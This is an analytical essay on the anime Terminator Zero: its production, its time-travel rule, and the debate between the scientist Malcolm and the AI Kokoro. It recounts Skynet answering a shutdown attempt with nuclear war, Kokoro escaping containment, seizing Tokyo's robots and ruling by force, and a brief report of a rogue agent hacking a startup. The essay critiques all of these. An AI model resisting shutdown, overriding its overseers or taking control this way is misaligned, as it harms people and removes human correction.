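# Terminator Zero and its artificial intelligence, Kokoro

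## The series, its makers and its story

*Terminator Zero* is an eight-episode anime series that Netflix released on 29 August 2024. The American screenwriter Mattson Tomlin created it and wrote every episode, and Masashi Kudō directed it. It was animated by Production I.G, the Japanese studio behind *Ghost in the Shell*. It is the first animated television entry in the *Terminator* franchise, which James Cameron and Gale Anne Hurd began with a film in 1984. Most of the story takes place in Tokyo around 29 August 1997. Malcolm Lee, a scientist there, has secretly built an artificial intelligence called Kokoro to fight another AI that is about to start a nuclear war. Kokoro must decide whether humanity deserves saving before she will help.

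The enemy AI is Skynet. In the films it is a military computer network that becomes self-aware and tries to exterminate humanity, beginning with a nuclear attack that the survivors call Judgment Day. *Terminator 2: Judgment Day* (1991) dates the attack to 29 August 1997, and the series keeps that date, as Netflix Tudum's *Happy Judgment Day* (2024) explains. In Tokyo, it is already 30 August during part of the attack. The survivors form the Resistance and fight Skynet's machines for decades. The most dangerous of these are the Terminators, robot assassins with living tissue over a metal skeleton, which lets them pass for people.

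Skynet also has time travel. In the 1984 film it sends a Terminator back to kill Sarah Connor before she can give birth to John, the future leader of the Resistance. The Resistance sends a soldier, Kyle Reese, to protect her, and Reese becomes John's father. *Terminator Zero* leaves out the Connors but again has a killer and a soldier arrive from the future to look for the same person.

### How the series came about

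Netflix and Skydance, which owns the *Terminator* rights, announced the project in February 2021, and Dressler (2021) reported it on the 26th in *Skydance Is Developing A ‘Terminator’ Anime Series For Netflix*. In Netflix's announcement, Production I.G's president, Mitsuhisa Ishikawa, said he had asked the director Mamoru Oshii what he thought of a *Terminator* anime. Oshii asked Ishikawa whether he was out of his mind, which Ishikawa took as a reason to go ahead.

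Tomlin joined after the three companies had agreed to work together. He was offered the job while directing *Mother/Android*, a film that is also about a robot apocalypse. In Animation Magazine's *‘Terminator Zero’ Showrunner Mattson Tomlin Reveals the Return of Skynet*, he says the whole job took four years. He hoped for five or six seasons that would follow Malcolm's children into old age, but Netflix cancelled the series after one.

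Tomlin wrote the scripts in English. Translators put them into Japanese, and Kudō directed the Japanese actors and made the animation in that language. In an interview with Baron (2024), in *The Rise of Terminator Zero*, Kudō says he then sent the finished episodes to Tomlin, who added and directed the English voices. Tomlin also rewrote the dialogue at that stage to fit the finished animation. The English dub is therefore neither simply his original script nor a translation of the Japanese dialogue, and a point that depends on Kokoro's exact wording in one version may not hold in the other.

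| Character | Who they are | English voice | Japanese voice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malcolm Lee | Scientist in Tokyo, maker of Kokoro | André Holland | Yūya Uchida |
| Kokoro | The AI he builds to oppose Skynet | Rosario Dawson | Atsumi Tanezaki |
| Eiko | Resistance soldier from 2022 | Sonoya Mizuno | Toa Yukinari |
| The Terminator | Assassin from the future | Timothy Olyphant | Yasuhiro Mamiya |
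| Misaki | The Lees' housekeeper and nanny | Sumalee Montano | Saori Hayami |
| Kenta | Malcolm's elder son | Armani Jackson | Hiro Shimono |
| Reika | Malcolm's daughter | Gideon Adlon | Miyuki Sato |
| Hiro | Malcolm's younger son | Carter Rockwood | Shizuka Ishigami |
| The Prophet | The Resistance's philosophical guide in 2022 | Ann Dowd | Mari Yokoo |

### Why Tokyo

The producers gave Tomlin a free hand but hoped for "some Japanese component", he recalls in Anime Corner's *Terminator Zero Creator and Showrunner Mattson Tomlin and Director Masashi Kudo*. He took this to mean a Japanese character, but proposed moving the whole story to Japan, partly because the artists who would spend years drawing it lived there, and partly because the films had never shown the other side of the world. The move also let him avoid another story about the Connors without contradicting the films. He explains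 in Nerdtropolis' *‘Terminator Zero’ Creator Mattson Tomlin on Crafting New Chapter* that John Connor still matters, but people in Japan have never heard of him.

Tomlin had not been to Japan when he started, and in one draft Eiko breaks into a truck and takes a gun from the glove compartment. The Japanese staff immediately objected that there would be no gun in there, Tomlin says in Anime Trending's *Terminator Zero’s Mattson Tomlin & Masashi Kudo Bring Judgement Day to Japan*. He panicked at first but came to like the restriction, because it forced Eiko to face a Terminator with almost nothing, much as Reese did in 1984. It also explains why so much of the action happens around police officers, since outside the military they are the people with guns to take.

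Having fewer guns also suited the other aim, which was to make the franchise frightening again. Tomlin thinks the second film turned *Terminator* into a series of expensive action pictures, whereas the first gave him nightmares as a child. Kudō had told a producer long before that he wanted to try a horror anime. They settled on a Terminator that looks nothing like Arnold Schwarzenegger, the bodybuilder who played the original. Theirs is lanky, pale and slightly cross-eyed, and Tomlin called him "the creepy fish man". In a sponsored feature, Den of Geek's *Terminator Zero*, Kudō also gives a practical reason for the change, which is that a giant white man could not hide in 1990s Japan. He adds that he wanted to bring a Japanese perspective to the horror of nuclear weapons, and he names the 1995 sarin attack on the Tokyo subway and that year's Hanshin earthquake as sources of the unease in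 the series.

Tomlin chose 1997 because he wanted characters to live through Judgment Day, which the first two films had shown only in dreams, visions and flashes forward or back. The series' 1997 differs slightly from the historical one. Networked service robots called 1NNOs are common in its Japan, and they become important once Kokoro controls them.

### The hunt

The story opens in 2022, decades into the war. Eiko fights a Terminator for data on Skynet's plans, drops the Terminator into a deep pit and escapes. The Prophet then assigns her to travel to 1997 and stop Malcolm Lee from launching Kokoro. The Terminator has recovered and is killing the people in the base around her when the time machine starts to carry her away.

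Netflix's publicity is inconsistent about Eiko's mission. A single Netflix Tudum article says that she goes back in time to protect Malcolm and, a few lines later, that she goes back to stop his launch. The second version describes her orders better. Bleeding Cool's *Terminator Zero Ends with Time Travel Paradoxes & Some Big Questions* supports it, explaining that in Eiko's future Kokoro threatens the survivors as well as Skynet. She ends up protecting the Lees because something else is trying to kill them.

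In 1997, Malcolm has been neglecting his children for his work. On the eve of Judgment Day his daughter Reika follows a robot cat to an abandoned shopping mall, and her brothers go after her without telling Misaki. The Terminator finds them there. Eiko arrives in time to stop it, and she, Misaki and the children run for a subway station, where Eiko and Reika are separated from Misaki and the two boys.

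Eiko and Reika escape in a stolen police car and hide in an office building, but are captured by an armed police unit, which takes them to a hospital. Reika tries to phone her father, but he is too busy with Kokoro to talk. Misaki and the boys go to a police station for help, where the officers find no record that she exists. The Terminator attacks the station, kills several officers and tears off Misaki's arm, and the boys see that their nanny is a machine.

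With Skynet's missiles already in the air, Malcolm brings Kokoro online by connecting her to the outside networks he has so far kept from her. The 1NNOs turn on the population within hours. The two groups try to meet at Cat Town, a theme park that the children's dead mother loved, but the Terminator gets to Kenta first by imitating Reika's voice. It drags him to Malcolm's building to force his father into the open. Eiko fights it there, and it crushes her hand. She reaches Malcolm only as the Terminator kills him. Kenta has to decide whether to destroy Kokoro, and he lets her live. The survivors go into hiding as Skynet and Kokoro begin a war.

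Sources disagree about who sent the Terminator. Netflix's explanation of the ending names Skynet. Bleeding Cool names an adult Kenta from a different future than Eiko's, and *‘Terminator Zero’ Ending Explained* (Wilson, 2024) also names Kenta. Kenta is the better answer, because in the last episode the Terminator tells the young Kenta that his older self will make peace with Skynet and send the Terminator back to destroy Kokoro. Netflix names Skynet while restating the premise, before discussing the finale's revelations, so it is probably describing what viewers believe for most of the season.

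### Where Malcolm and Eiko come from

From the first episode Malcolm has nightmares of nuclear war, which are memories, though they look like premonitions. He was born in the world Skynet ruined, some time after 2022, the year from which Eiko travels back. He grew up in a Resistance that, according to Wilson, conscripted children as young as five. He came to believe that humans could live with machines that had free will, and he built Misaki from salvaged parts to show it. When other members of the Resistance discovered the work, he killed several of them to protect her, and the two fled into the past.

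Wilson says they arrived in the late 1980s. Bleeding Cool and Dexerto's *Terminator Zero ending explained* both give 1983, and Dexerto counts fourteen years from then to Judgment Day, so 1983 is the safer date. Malcolm found a job at a robotics company, Cortex, married, had three children and lost his wife. He also built Kokoro, using technology nobody else in 1997 could have had.

In the last revelation, the dying Malcolm recognises Eiko as his mother. She does not understand, because she has never had a child, and according to Netflix she does not know who the father could be. This makes Kenta, Reika and Hiro, whom she has spent two days trying to keep alive, her grandchildren.

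### What a traveller can change

All of these journeys follow one rule, which viewers first hear in the fifth episode. We've Got Back Issues' *Terminator Zero* (2024) highlights the moment when Eiko, badly shaken, tells Reika that everyone who goes into the past creates a new timeline. The sixth episode goes back to 2022 to show the Prophet teaching Eiko this rule. The Prophet says that time runs in a line for people who stay put, but a traveller arrives in "a past, not the past", as quoted in Den of Geek's *Netflix’s Terminator Zero Explains the Franchise’s Complicated Timeline*. From the moment she arrives, the traveller is in a different timeline from the one she left.

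Suppose Skynet is losing to a general and sends a Terminator back to kill him as a boy. The boy's death creates a new timeline without him, but in the timeline where Skynet gave the order, the general is still alive and winning. According to the Prophet, Skynet has never understood this. Britt points out in *The Terminator Franchise Just Fixed A Big Time-Travel Plot Hole* that the same reasoning applies to humans. If the Resistance prevents Judgment Day in another timeline, it spares the people there but does nothing for its own.

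Britt says the Prophet's rule helps reconcile the older films, and it partly does. Sequels that contradict each other can each have their own timeline, which suits Tomlin, who treats all of them as valid. The rule fits the 1984 film less well because, as Den of Geek notes, that film's plot is more or less a closed loop, in which John Connor sends back Reese, who becomes John's father. Taken strictly, the rule forbids this, because Reese would land in a new timeline and father a different John. Wilson doubts that the theory is very well thought out.

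Eiko and Malcolm raise the same difficulty. Bleeding Cool wonders whether Eiko is caught in a loop and has to give birth to Malcolm for these events to happen, and Wilson thinks she would need to return to her original timeline for the facts to be consistent. The rule allows a simpler explanation, though the season never states it. Malcolm's mother can be the Eiko of the timeline he left, and the woman he meets in 1997 another Eiko, who may never have a son. But if the adult Kenta sent the Terminator to secure his own future, as Bleeding Cool supposes, he made the same mistake as Skynet, because nothing the Terminator did in 1997 could affect him.

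The rule affects Eiko more immediately. She leaves her friends in the middle of a massacre, knowing that even complete success will not bring any of them back. "Then what's the point of any of it?" she asks the Prophet. In *Terminator Zero Just Borrowed an Idea from the Saga’s Worst Movie*, Scott treats this scene as the heart of her story. The A.V. Club also finds the dilemma of why she should care about a world full of strangers more interesting than her fights. Malcolm had faced that choice before her and had given up his own world for good in 1983. As he dies, he asks her to look after her grandchildren, which gives her a reason to care about this world.

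## What Kokoro and Malcolm say: is humanity worth saving?

While the Terminator hunts his children across Tokyo, Malcolm spends most of the season shut in a chamber with Kokoro, trying to persuade her to defend humanity. He can't order her to. ComingSoon's *Kokoro vs. Skynet* points out that Skynet had a job from the start, coordinating military forces, whereas Kokoro has free will and no set mission. Malcolm is betting that, given the choice, she will help.

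### One character, three figures

In a seventh-episode flashback, Malcolm asks the new AI what it would like to be called, and it chooses Kokoro, the Japanese word for heart, mind and spirit. Tomlin wrote Kokoro as a single character. He told Anime Corner that Kudō had the idea to split her into three, and the two then worked out a ghostly look for the avatars, which represent three parts of a person.

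The Terminator Wiki compares these holograms to goddesses. The blue one is coldly logical, the red one distant and the green one the most curious. Kokoro can also appear as a giant eye. Malcolm has been trying for years to bring the three holograms together, but they merge into one golden figure only in the last episode. Dexerto's *Kokoro in Terminator Zero explained* reads them as spiritual, intellectual and emotional ways of asking why people should live. On that reading, a good argument alone could not have been enough, because it would have satisfied only one of the three.

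Kudō expected viewers to see Kokoro as human regardless of what he and Tomlin intended. He told Anime Corner that people already humanise Siri, Apple's voice assistant, because it answers them, and that dialogue would lead viewers to humanise Kokoro too. She does little except talk in the first four episodes.

### The debate, episode by episode

The first conversation takes place on the morning of 29 August. Diffchecker's *Terminator Zero episode 1 (sub - dub)* compares the Japanese version's subtitles with the English dub's, and the two barely differ in this scene. Kokoro notices that Malcolm is scared and asks what he is scared of. "Judgment," he says, which could mean the coming attack or her verdict. He tells her that people have walked the path to judgment many times, but she could change their fate if he brought her online before the next day ends. "But how do you know that I will?"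 she asks, and he admits he doesn't. They also recall her first question to him, "Why am I here?"

Far Out's *AI, ethics and accelerationism* quotes Kokoro's argument in the second episode that people turn every promising invention into a weapon. She says Skynet is one of those weapons, so Malcolm is wrong to blame it for what humans have brought on themselves. By her argument, she is "just another weapon" too, since he built her to fight. She suggests that the world might be better off without people and asks, "What makes you think humanity is worth saving?" Movieguide's *TERMINATOR ZERO Episodes 1.1-1.2* complains that the best reply anyone gives in the first two episodes is that it isn't so simple.

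Kokoro makes another argument in the third episode, according to the Terminator Wiki's summary. As a clock counts down to the attack, Malcolm calls it the end of the world. Kokoro objects that hundreds of thousands of people will survive the blasts and have children, and asks whether the attack could be just another page of history. Malcolm describes the wasteland of ash and corpses he has seen in his nightmares, where whole continents are so poisonous that stepping on the soil kills. She calls this a holocaust and explains where the word comes from.

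Kokoro also notices that Malcolm knows a lot about an event that hasn't happened but is vague about how he knows it. When she accuses him of withholding something, he admits it and says he fears the knowledge would make her betray humanity. Annoyed, she asks what purpose saving humans would serve, apart from satisfying their own wish to survive, and asks him to name one good thing humanity has done for the world.

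Malcolm can't name one, nor can he think of a time when humanity lived in peace. He talks about the human will to survive, but Kokoro has just asked for a reason beyond it. He then concedes humanity's sins and says he can show her that people can change. When Kokoro asks how, he says the method doesn't matter and asks whether she would save them if he did it. The three figures think about this and don't answer.

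By the fourth episode, Malcolm has an hour left. He doesn't take a phone call from Reika, which displeases Kokoro. He is still pleading for more time when the missiles launch. Kokoro asks him to bring her online so that she can make an informed decision, and he gives in.

Once online, Kokoro confirms that everything Malcolm predicted has come true, but she doesn't take his side. In the Terminator Wiki's account of the fifth episode, she says that Skynet is his enemy but not necessarily hers, though it may become so. She makes the missiles aimed at Japan explode harmlessly, which gives Malcolm the extra time he wanted, but she also seizes Tokyo. When he proposes that they work together, she refuses and reminds him that the word "robot" goes back to a word for slave (it comes from the Czech for forced labour). He doesn't dispute her reasoning. She tells him that he is now her weapon. She has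 kept people alive because they may hold the key to beating Skynet, but he must still give her one compelling reason to spare them.

In the sixth episode, Malcolm stops defending humanity in general and tells Kokoro about his wife, who died in a bus accident. In the seventh, Kokoro plays him "Clair de Lune", Debussy's famous piano piece, and he doesn't recognise it. She tells him she knows he is wearing a disguise. He gives in and confesses that he comes from the future, then tells her about his life there and about Misaki, whom he describes as Kokoro's mother. He then urges Kokoro to bring his family to the building and to prepare for the Terminator.

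The Terminator arrives with Kenta as its hostage and demands that Malcolm shut Kokoro down. Misaki attacks the Terminator to protect the children. Malcolm is then fatally wounded defending Kenta, and as he dies he asks Kokoro whether she finally understands why humanity is worth saving.

### How good is her case?

Kokoro's claim about inventions is false as stated. Vaccination had wiped out smallpox by 1980, and nobody turned the vaccine into a weapon. Malcolm could have mentioned this, but Kokoro had challenged him to name something good for the world, and she might have replied that the vaccine was only good for people. A better example would have been the Montreal Protocol of 1987, in which governments agreed to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. Kokoro could still have answered that humans were only repairing their own damage, but people did change their behaviour,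 which is what Malcolm says he can show her.

Far Out assumes that Kokoro has all human data when she asks these questions. According to the Terminator Wiki, she gets that access only in the fifth episode, after Malcolm connects her, so her first verdict rests on whatever she could find inside a closed laboratory. Missing information doesn't seem to explain that verdict, however, because she doesn't soften after reading the complete record, and she takes over the city.

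Matthew Fox and Riki Hayashi (2024), in a *Superhero Ethics* podcast on the series, disagree about how to explain this. Hayashi thinks a computer that saw everything humans do might well come to the same conclusion. He says stories of this kind usually answer that the machine has overlooked love and families. He agrees that those exist, but says that on a historical scale people are destroying their planet. Fox thinks Kokoro lacks compassion, and that someone reasoning only from self-preservation sees any other being as a possible threat and never considers that other lives have value in themselves. Fox's explanation fits the story better, because watching people affects Kokoro, while more facts don't.

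According to Fox, Kokoro also argues that Skynet learned from humans to fear whatever is different from it and to survive by any means, and that it is right to expect humans to try to destroy it. The episode summaries leave this argument out. It may well explain Skynet's behaviour, but it doesn't excuse it. If violence and fear count against humanity, they count against Skynet as well, and Kokoro would have no more reason to stand aside for one than for the other.

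Kokoro's "page of history" argument is her weakest. The world had almost six billion people in 1997. If hundreds of thousands survived, more than 99.9 per cent would be dead. The argument works only if the survival of the species is all that matters. It also clashes with her suggestion that the world would be better off without humans. If the survivors are going to repopulate the planet, Judgment Day won't rid the world of humans, and it will have poisoned whole continents. Malcolm has described the poisoned soil to her, but he doesn't seem to draw this conclusion from it.

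Kokoro also demands that humanity show some merit. We usually think it is wrong to kill people whether or not they have done anything for the world. Malcolm's son Hiro is a small boy who has invented nothing and fought in no wars, and Skynet's missiles would kill him with everybody else. By searching his memory for a good deed, Malcolm accepts that people have to earn their lives, which leaves him with a question he can't answer.

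Kokoro has a fairer version of this argument. Malcolm wants her to fight a war for humans, not just leave them alone, and somebody who has no right to kill a stranger may still ask why she should risk herself for him. Her complaint that she is a weapon is strongest here, because Malcolm built her for this war and, though he talks of free will, would accept only one choice. But the argument is no longer a good defence once she sends armed robots into the streets. From then on she is harming people herself, and they shouldn't have to prove their worth to her to be spared.

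### What Malcolm hides

On the morning of the first conversation, Malcolm tells Kenta, "If you understand something, it can never truly control you." He then goes to work and keeps Kokoro from understanding what she most needs to know, which by his own rule makes her easier to control.

It also damages his case. He is asking her to trust humanity, but the only human she talks to doesn't trust her. He tells her he has proof of what is coming, but offers her a nightmare, which she can't check. The truth would have been much stronger evidence. When she suggested that Judgment Day might be just another page of history, he could have told her that he grew up after it and that the war was still going on decades later.

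Malcolm's fear of telling Kokoro the truth about his past is partly reasonable, since he doesn't know what she will do and a mistake could end the human species. That past includes child soldiers and the comrades he killed to save Misaki, so it would likely support her low opinion of people. She is already inclined to side against humans, and his story might give her enough reason to do it. The series never says exactly which part he is afraid of.

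Malcolm gets little credit for honesty when he confesses, because Kokoro has already seen through him. But the confession changes what his death can mean to her. Without it, she would have seen a neglectful father who wouldn't take his daughter's call run to save his son at the last minute. Because he confessed, she knows what he has been working for since he left his own world, and she can see what he has sacrificed for his children's safety.

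### Why she changes her mind

Tomlin says Malcolm's sacrifice persuades Kokoro. He told Netflix that Malcolm's death manages to "flip the switch on Kokoro", but he also counts as part of the sacrifice the time, energy and relationships with his children, above all Kenta, that Malcolm gave up to save the world. Tomlin thinks viewers may want to see Malcolm punished as a bad father until they understand why he became one. Far Out also says that Kokoro learns the importance of sacrifice from Malcolm.

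Dexerto's article on Kokoro gives a different reason, that people aspire to be better. Dexerto's explanation of the ending combines the two reasons. It calls Malcolm's death the catalyst but says Kokoro is moved by the human ability to inspire others. This explanation is closest to what she tells Kenta as he stands at the EMP trigger. The Terminator Wiki, Dexerto and the unsigned explainer *terminator zero kokoro ai explained* agree on the substance of her speech. She thinks the worst humans and the worst machines are much alike. Malcolm has shown her humanity at its best, and this makes her want to be the best of her own kind by opposing Skynet and defending people.

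The two explanations are compatible, because seeing the sacrifice is what stirs her aspiration. But her speech is mostly about herself. She doesn't tell Kenta that humanity has passed her test, and she doesn't withdraw her charges about war and weapons. She has found something to admire and decided to imitate it. That decision also gives her an answer to the first question she asked Malcolm, "Why am I here?", but her question about what purpose humans serve never gets a direct reply.

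Malcolm's death can show what people are capable of, but not what most people are like. Kokoro has billions of lives to consider, and one brave death changes the average very little. But Malcolm offers to prove only that humans can change, and one example is enough for that. He is a fairly good example, since he neglects Kenta for his work and then dies for him.

A sceptic could object that parents of many species will die for their young, so Malcolm has only shown the wish to survive, extended to his children, and Kokoro already set that wish aside in the third episode. According to Dexerto, she sees people dedicating themselves to goals beyond procreation and dominance, but that describes the years Malcolm gave to Kokoro better than it describes his death. A stranger dying for someone else's child would have been clearer evidence. The series has such a scene in Eiko's memories of 2022,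 where her friend Annie puts herself between a Terminator and a child, but Kokoro never sees it.

Fox suspects that Malcolm ends up arranging situations in which Kokoro can watch people put others first. This suspicion has some basis, since Malcolm asked her to bring his family to the building when he knew that the Terminator was coming. However, he couldn't have faked what she saw there. His earlier words had been easy to say, and Kokoro had good reason to discount them because he was hiding something.

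Kokoro also watches a machine, the children's nanny Misaki, who fights the Terminator to protect them before Malcolm does. According to the Terminator Wiki, Kokoro's three figures are already starting to merge during these events, so Malcolm's death may have completed a change that Misaki helped to begin. If Kokoro wants to be the best of her own kind, it would make sense for her to learn from Misaki too, because Misaki is the best example she has.

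## What Kokoro does with power, and how she differs from Skynet

When Kokoro decides to be the best of her kind, Skynet is the only other machine with comparable power. Viewers of the films know what Skynet did with its power, although the first two films tell it slightly differently.

In *The Terminator*, Kyle Reese tells a police psychologist that the enemy is "a computer defense system built for SAC-NORAD by Cyberdyne Systems", as Filmsite's *The Terminator (1984)* quotes him. SAC was the command that ran America's nuclear bombers and land-based missiles, and NORAD watches for attacks on North America. According to Reese, the military trusted the new system to run everything, but it saw all people as a threat, including the ones it worked for, and decided in a microsecond to exterminate them.

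*Terminator 2* adds a provocation for Skynet's attack. Skynet goes online on 4 August 1997, removing human decisions from strategic defence, and becomes self-aware in the early hours of 29 August. In The Conversation's summary of the backstory, humans panic and try to shut Skynet down. It responds by launching nuclear missiles at Russia, knowing that Russia will fire back and kill its enemies in America. The screenplay, quoted on the website of the digital art organisation Rhizome, puts the dead at three billion.

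The attempted shutdown makes Skynet easier to understand, but self-defence accounts for very little of what it does. In response to a threat from a few operators, it killed billions of people who had never heard of it, then hunted the survivors for decades.

### The two AIs compared

| | Skynet in the first two films | Kokoro |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | To run America's nuclear defence | None fixed in advance, though Malcolm hopes she will fight Skynet |
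| Freedom to choose | Its makers plan for none, and it takes its freedom by force | Malcolm gives her free will on purpose |
| Time taken to decide | A microsecond, according to Reese | Years of talks with Malcolm, and no verdict until he is dying |
| Treatment of humans | Nuclear war, slave labour and extermination | She saves Japan from the missiles, but confines civilians and kills people who resist |
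| Willingness to be persuaded | Nobody tries | She keeps asking for reasons, even after seizing the city |

Dexerto contrasts Skynet's "arbitrary" decisions with Kokoro's ability to combine emotion with reason. That is a little unfair to Skynet, whose attack on Russia is carefully calculated. How people treated the two AIs before they decided seems more important. When Skynet became self-aware, the people around it tried to turn it off. Malcolm spent years talking to Kokoro and let her refuse him. Nobody tried this with Skynet in the first two films, so we don't know whether it would have listened.

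When Reese says "It can't be bargained with. It can't be reasoned with", he is talking about the Terminator chasing Sarah, not Skynet (Filmsite, *Greatest Film Scenes*). The series gives some reason to think Skynet can bargain, since an older Kenta supposedly makes peace with it.

Tomlin wanted Malcolm and Kokoro to discuss what Skynet would do if it won. "What does Skynet want?" he asks in Temple of Geek's *Creating the ‘Terminator: Zero’ Story with Mattson Tomlin*. In the first two films, Skynet wants to survive and kill its enemies, but it has no obvious plans for the world afterwards. Kokoro wants to know what she is for, which gives Malcolm a question he can discuss with her.

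Kokoro and Skynet differ less in speed than they appear to in the table. Kokoro takes years to decide whether people deserve her help, but she starts using force against them within minutes of going online.

### How she gets loose

Until the attack, Malcolm keeps Kokoro under tight control. In the Diffchecker text of the first episode, his staff let no outside electronic devices into the laboratory, analyse the data from each session and watch for energy surges, of which there have been five overnight. Nobody may interrupt him while he is with her. His main safeguards are her isolation from outside networks and the EMP.

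Malcolm brings Kokoro online when the missiles are already in the air. If he keeps her offline, they will hit Japan and probably kill him, his children and everyone else in Tokyo, but she might stop them if he connects her. For the people of Tokyo, connecting her is a reasonable gamble even if the odds are poor.

It was a worse gamble for the rest of the world. Some people elsewhere would survive Skynet's attack, and a second hostile AI could kill them. In the Terminator Wiki's summary of the fifth episode, Eiko, who has lived in such a future, tells Reika that humanity is doomed whether Skynet and Kokoro join forces or fight each other. Malcolm's earlier mistake was having no other plan. He had known the date of the attack since he arrived in 1983, but in the last hour his only option was still an AI that hadn't agreed to help him.

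Kokoro stops the missiles aimed at Japan before Malcolm has persuaded her that the people there are worth saving. However, her hardware is in Tokyo, so a purely selfish machine would have done the same. Other missiles hit much of the rest of the world.

She then takes over the 1NNOs, many of which are in storage under the city. According to We've Got Back Issues, the robots kill armed police and soldiers first and then round up civilians. When the army sends tanks, the robots overwhelm them. Kokoro films her robots killing soldiers or taking them hostage, and Malcolm has to watch from her chamber.

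Kokoro's robots appear to kill people who are armed and spare people who aren't, but not consistently. At the hospital, one of them walks up to Eiko, who is strapped to a stretcher, takes a gun from a dead officer and leaves her alone. Reika cuts Eiko free and reaches for a gun, but Eiko stops her, and a 1NNO watching them decides they are no threat and goes away. Shortly before this, however, a 1NNO at the same hospital killed a doctor who was pleading for help. Either Kokoro allows exceptions or she doesn't control her robots very closely, so the people she is detaining can't count on being spared because they are unarmed.

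She addresses the public only after all this. She tells them she has saved Japan from an American missile strike and will protect them from now on, and she warns them not to rebel.

### Protection by force

Kokoro justifies the takeover by saying she refuses to be Malcolm's slave or weapon. Her remark about the origin of the word "robot" is awkward because the word comes from Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), in which artificial workers revolt against their makers and kill nearly every human.

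It's fair for her to refuse his orders, but that doesn't entitle her to order other people about. Most people in Tokyo hadn't enslaved her or even known she existed. She also doesn't object to using others as weapons, since she intends to use humans that way.

Kokoro's use of the 1NNOs is another problem for her argument. She objects to the enslavement of robots, but she takes over an army of them and sends them to fight tanks. If the robots have minds, she has become their master. If they don't, they were never slaves, and her complaint in 1997 applies only to herself and Misaki.

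Kokoro could better justify her rule as an emergency measure. Skynet might attack again at any moment, and the Japanese army couldn't stop its missiles. Soldiers might also have attacked Kokoro, thinking she was part of the same enemy. Human governments have declared martial law in less serious emergencies. But she had already stopped the missiles when she sent out the 1NNOs, so she didn't need to occupy Tokyo to stop them. She also gives no end date for her rule.

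The occupation doesn't even protect people from the one enemy machine in the city. The Terminator cuts open the roof of its mouth to reach a socket, plugs in the head of a 1NNO and wears it on its shoulder. Kokoro's robots then mistake the Terminator for one of their own, and it continues hunting the Lees.

Kokoro's rule is far better than Skynet's for the people of Japan, because most of them are alive, but it is still a tyranny. She decides who goes free and who dies. Nobody can appeal her decisions, and perhaps only the EMP could remove her. *Terminator Introduces A New AI to Rival Skynet*, on ComicBook.com, describes Malcolm as appealing for "a benevolent protector of humanity". For most of the second half of the season, Kokoro is a protector but not a benevolent one. Netflix's synopsis of the seventh episode also mentions his "desire to build a god", which makes her refusal to take orders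 unsurprising.

Kokoro's change of heart gives her a better reason to protect people, but they still have no say in how she does it. Neither the Terminator Wiki nor The Mary Sue's *The ending of ‘Terminator Zero’ leaves the future wide open* mentions her ending martial law.

### Misaki

Malcolm created Misaki, his first machine with free will, in 2045 by reprogramming a processor from a Terminator. She chose her own name and came to want to make things and look after people, whereas Skynet wanted to destroy them. In the 1980s she gave up her processor so that Malcolm could activate Kokoro, and she became a blank slate again. Netflix says her memories went into Kokoro's personality, and describes Misaki as having emotions and a conscience.

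By 1997, Misaki is the Lees' housekeeper and doesn't know she is a machine. The first episode has two jokes about this that make sense only later. A 1NNO in a shop doesn't respond to her, and a man there blames its sensor. Later, one of the children complains that Malcolm works with technology all day but won't let them have "one lousy robot at home".

Kokoro's complaint about slavery fits Misaki rather well. She works for a man who knows what she is and has apparently never told her. She gave up her processor to help him, but the Misaki who now runs his errands can't remember agreeing to it.

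When the Terminator tears off her arm, Misaki is as shocked as the boys are. They hide with her in a junkyard, where Kenta decides she is just like the 1NNOs and wants to deactivate her with a screwdriver. Skynet responded to a similar threat by starting a nuclear war, but Misaki takes the screwdriver away from him. When she tells him she cares about the three children, he answers that this is only her programming, and she gets out of the car in tears. Kenta later apologises and gives her a new arm from a broken 1NNO.

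Kenta is probably right that Misaki's feelings have a cause, but so do his. He didn't choose to love his brother and sister either. The children mainly need to know whether Misaki will still look after them when it harms her, and she has just lost an arm doing so.

Misaki isn't harmless, however. In the sixth episode, she kills several people to protect Hiro, and Kenta threatens her again before he relents. She has told him that she cares about protecting the children, not about finding their father. We might admire this in a parent, but it would be alarming in Kokoro, who has a whole country to look after. Still, Misaki fights off specific threats to the children and claims no right to rule everyone else.

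Eiko takes longer to trust Misaki. Misaki tended her wounds in the third episode, but Eiko becomes hostile on learning that Misaki is a machine, and Reika has to persuade her to relent. Eiko's suspicion is understandable, because in her world a machine that looks human has usually come to kill someone. But by then, how Misaki has treated her is better evidence than what Misaki is made of, and Reika is right to make her consider it.

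Misaki's memories may well have contributed to Kokoro's eventual goodness, but Kokoro already had them when she sent the 1NNOs into the streets.

### Tomlin and Kudō on AI

Tomlin told Anime Corner that he wasn't trying to tell a "robots equal bad" story, and that he didn't think the original films were like that either. His example is *Terminator 2*, in which Sarah Connor realises that a machine with the face of her would-be killer may be the best father her son could have. Misaki takes this idea further. The original Misaki developed a will of her own and chose to care for people, whereas the film's machine is on John's side because his older self reprogrammed it.

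Tomlin is more worried about AI outside fiction. At the Anime NYC convention in 2024, he called it "very scary to me on a personal level", according to Popverse's *Even the Terminator anime showrunner says AI art "scary on a personal level"*. He had seen AI pictures go quickly from people with too many fingers to images he could barely tell from photographs. He also shared Kokoro's view that humans turn every tool into a weapon. But he thinks AI could do a lot of good in the right hands, as long as it doesn't put comic book artists out of work. He told Temple of Geek that he shares Malcolm's belief that AI has a good side. He seems to agree with both characters, which may be one reason neither wins the debate easily.

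Tomlin doesn't expect a real war with machines to look like his series. In Den of Geek's sponsored feature, he predicts that it would involve "misinformation, bank accounts, and phishing scams". In July 2026, *James Cameron tried to warn us* (Kellman and Bahr, 2026) reported that "Skynet Day" had become shorthand for an incident in which an OpenAI agent went rogue and hacked into a startup. That incident is much closer to Tomlin's prediction than to an attack by an armed robot.

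Kudō talks more about the human characters. He told Den of Geek that characters in a dystopia let him show the worst of human nature and also express love. His point that dialogue humanises machines is most relevant to the last episode, where Kokoro's life depends on a conversation.

### Kenta at the EMP

Tomlin had already used an EMP in *Mother/Android*, but he told Nerdtropolis that the film struggled to explain how it worked, and he wanted another try. In the series, according to We've Got Back Issues, the device would disable all the machines in the building. These include Kokoro and presumably Misaki, whom Kenta has just repaired.

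The Terminator drags Kenta to the device and tells him to set it off. Eiko had said that the Terminator wanted to make Malcolm reprogram Kokoro, but by the time it reaches the building it wants her shut down. It says that an older Kenta, at peace with Skynet, gave it the order.

If this is true, Kenta should take it seriously, because his older self has decades more experience with both AIs and may know something terrible about Kokoro. But Kenta has only the word of a Terminator that caught him by imitating his sister's voice and has just killed his father. Even if the story is true, the older Kenta might have made peace because he was losing. The Terminator's journey also created a new timeline, so this Kokoro may not turn out like the one he fought.

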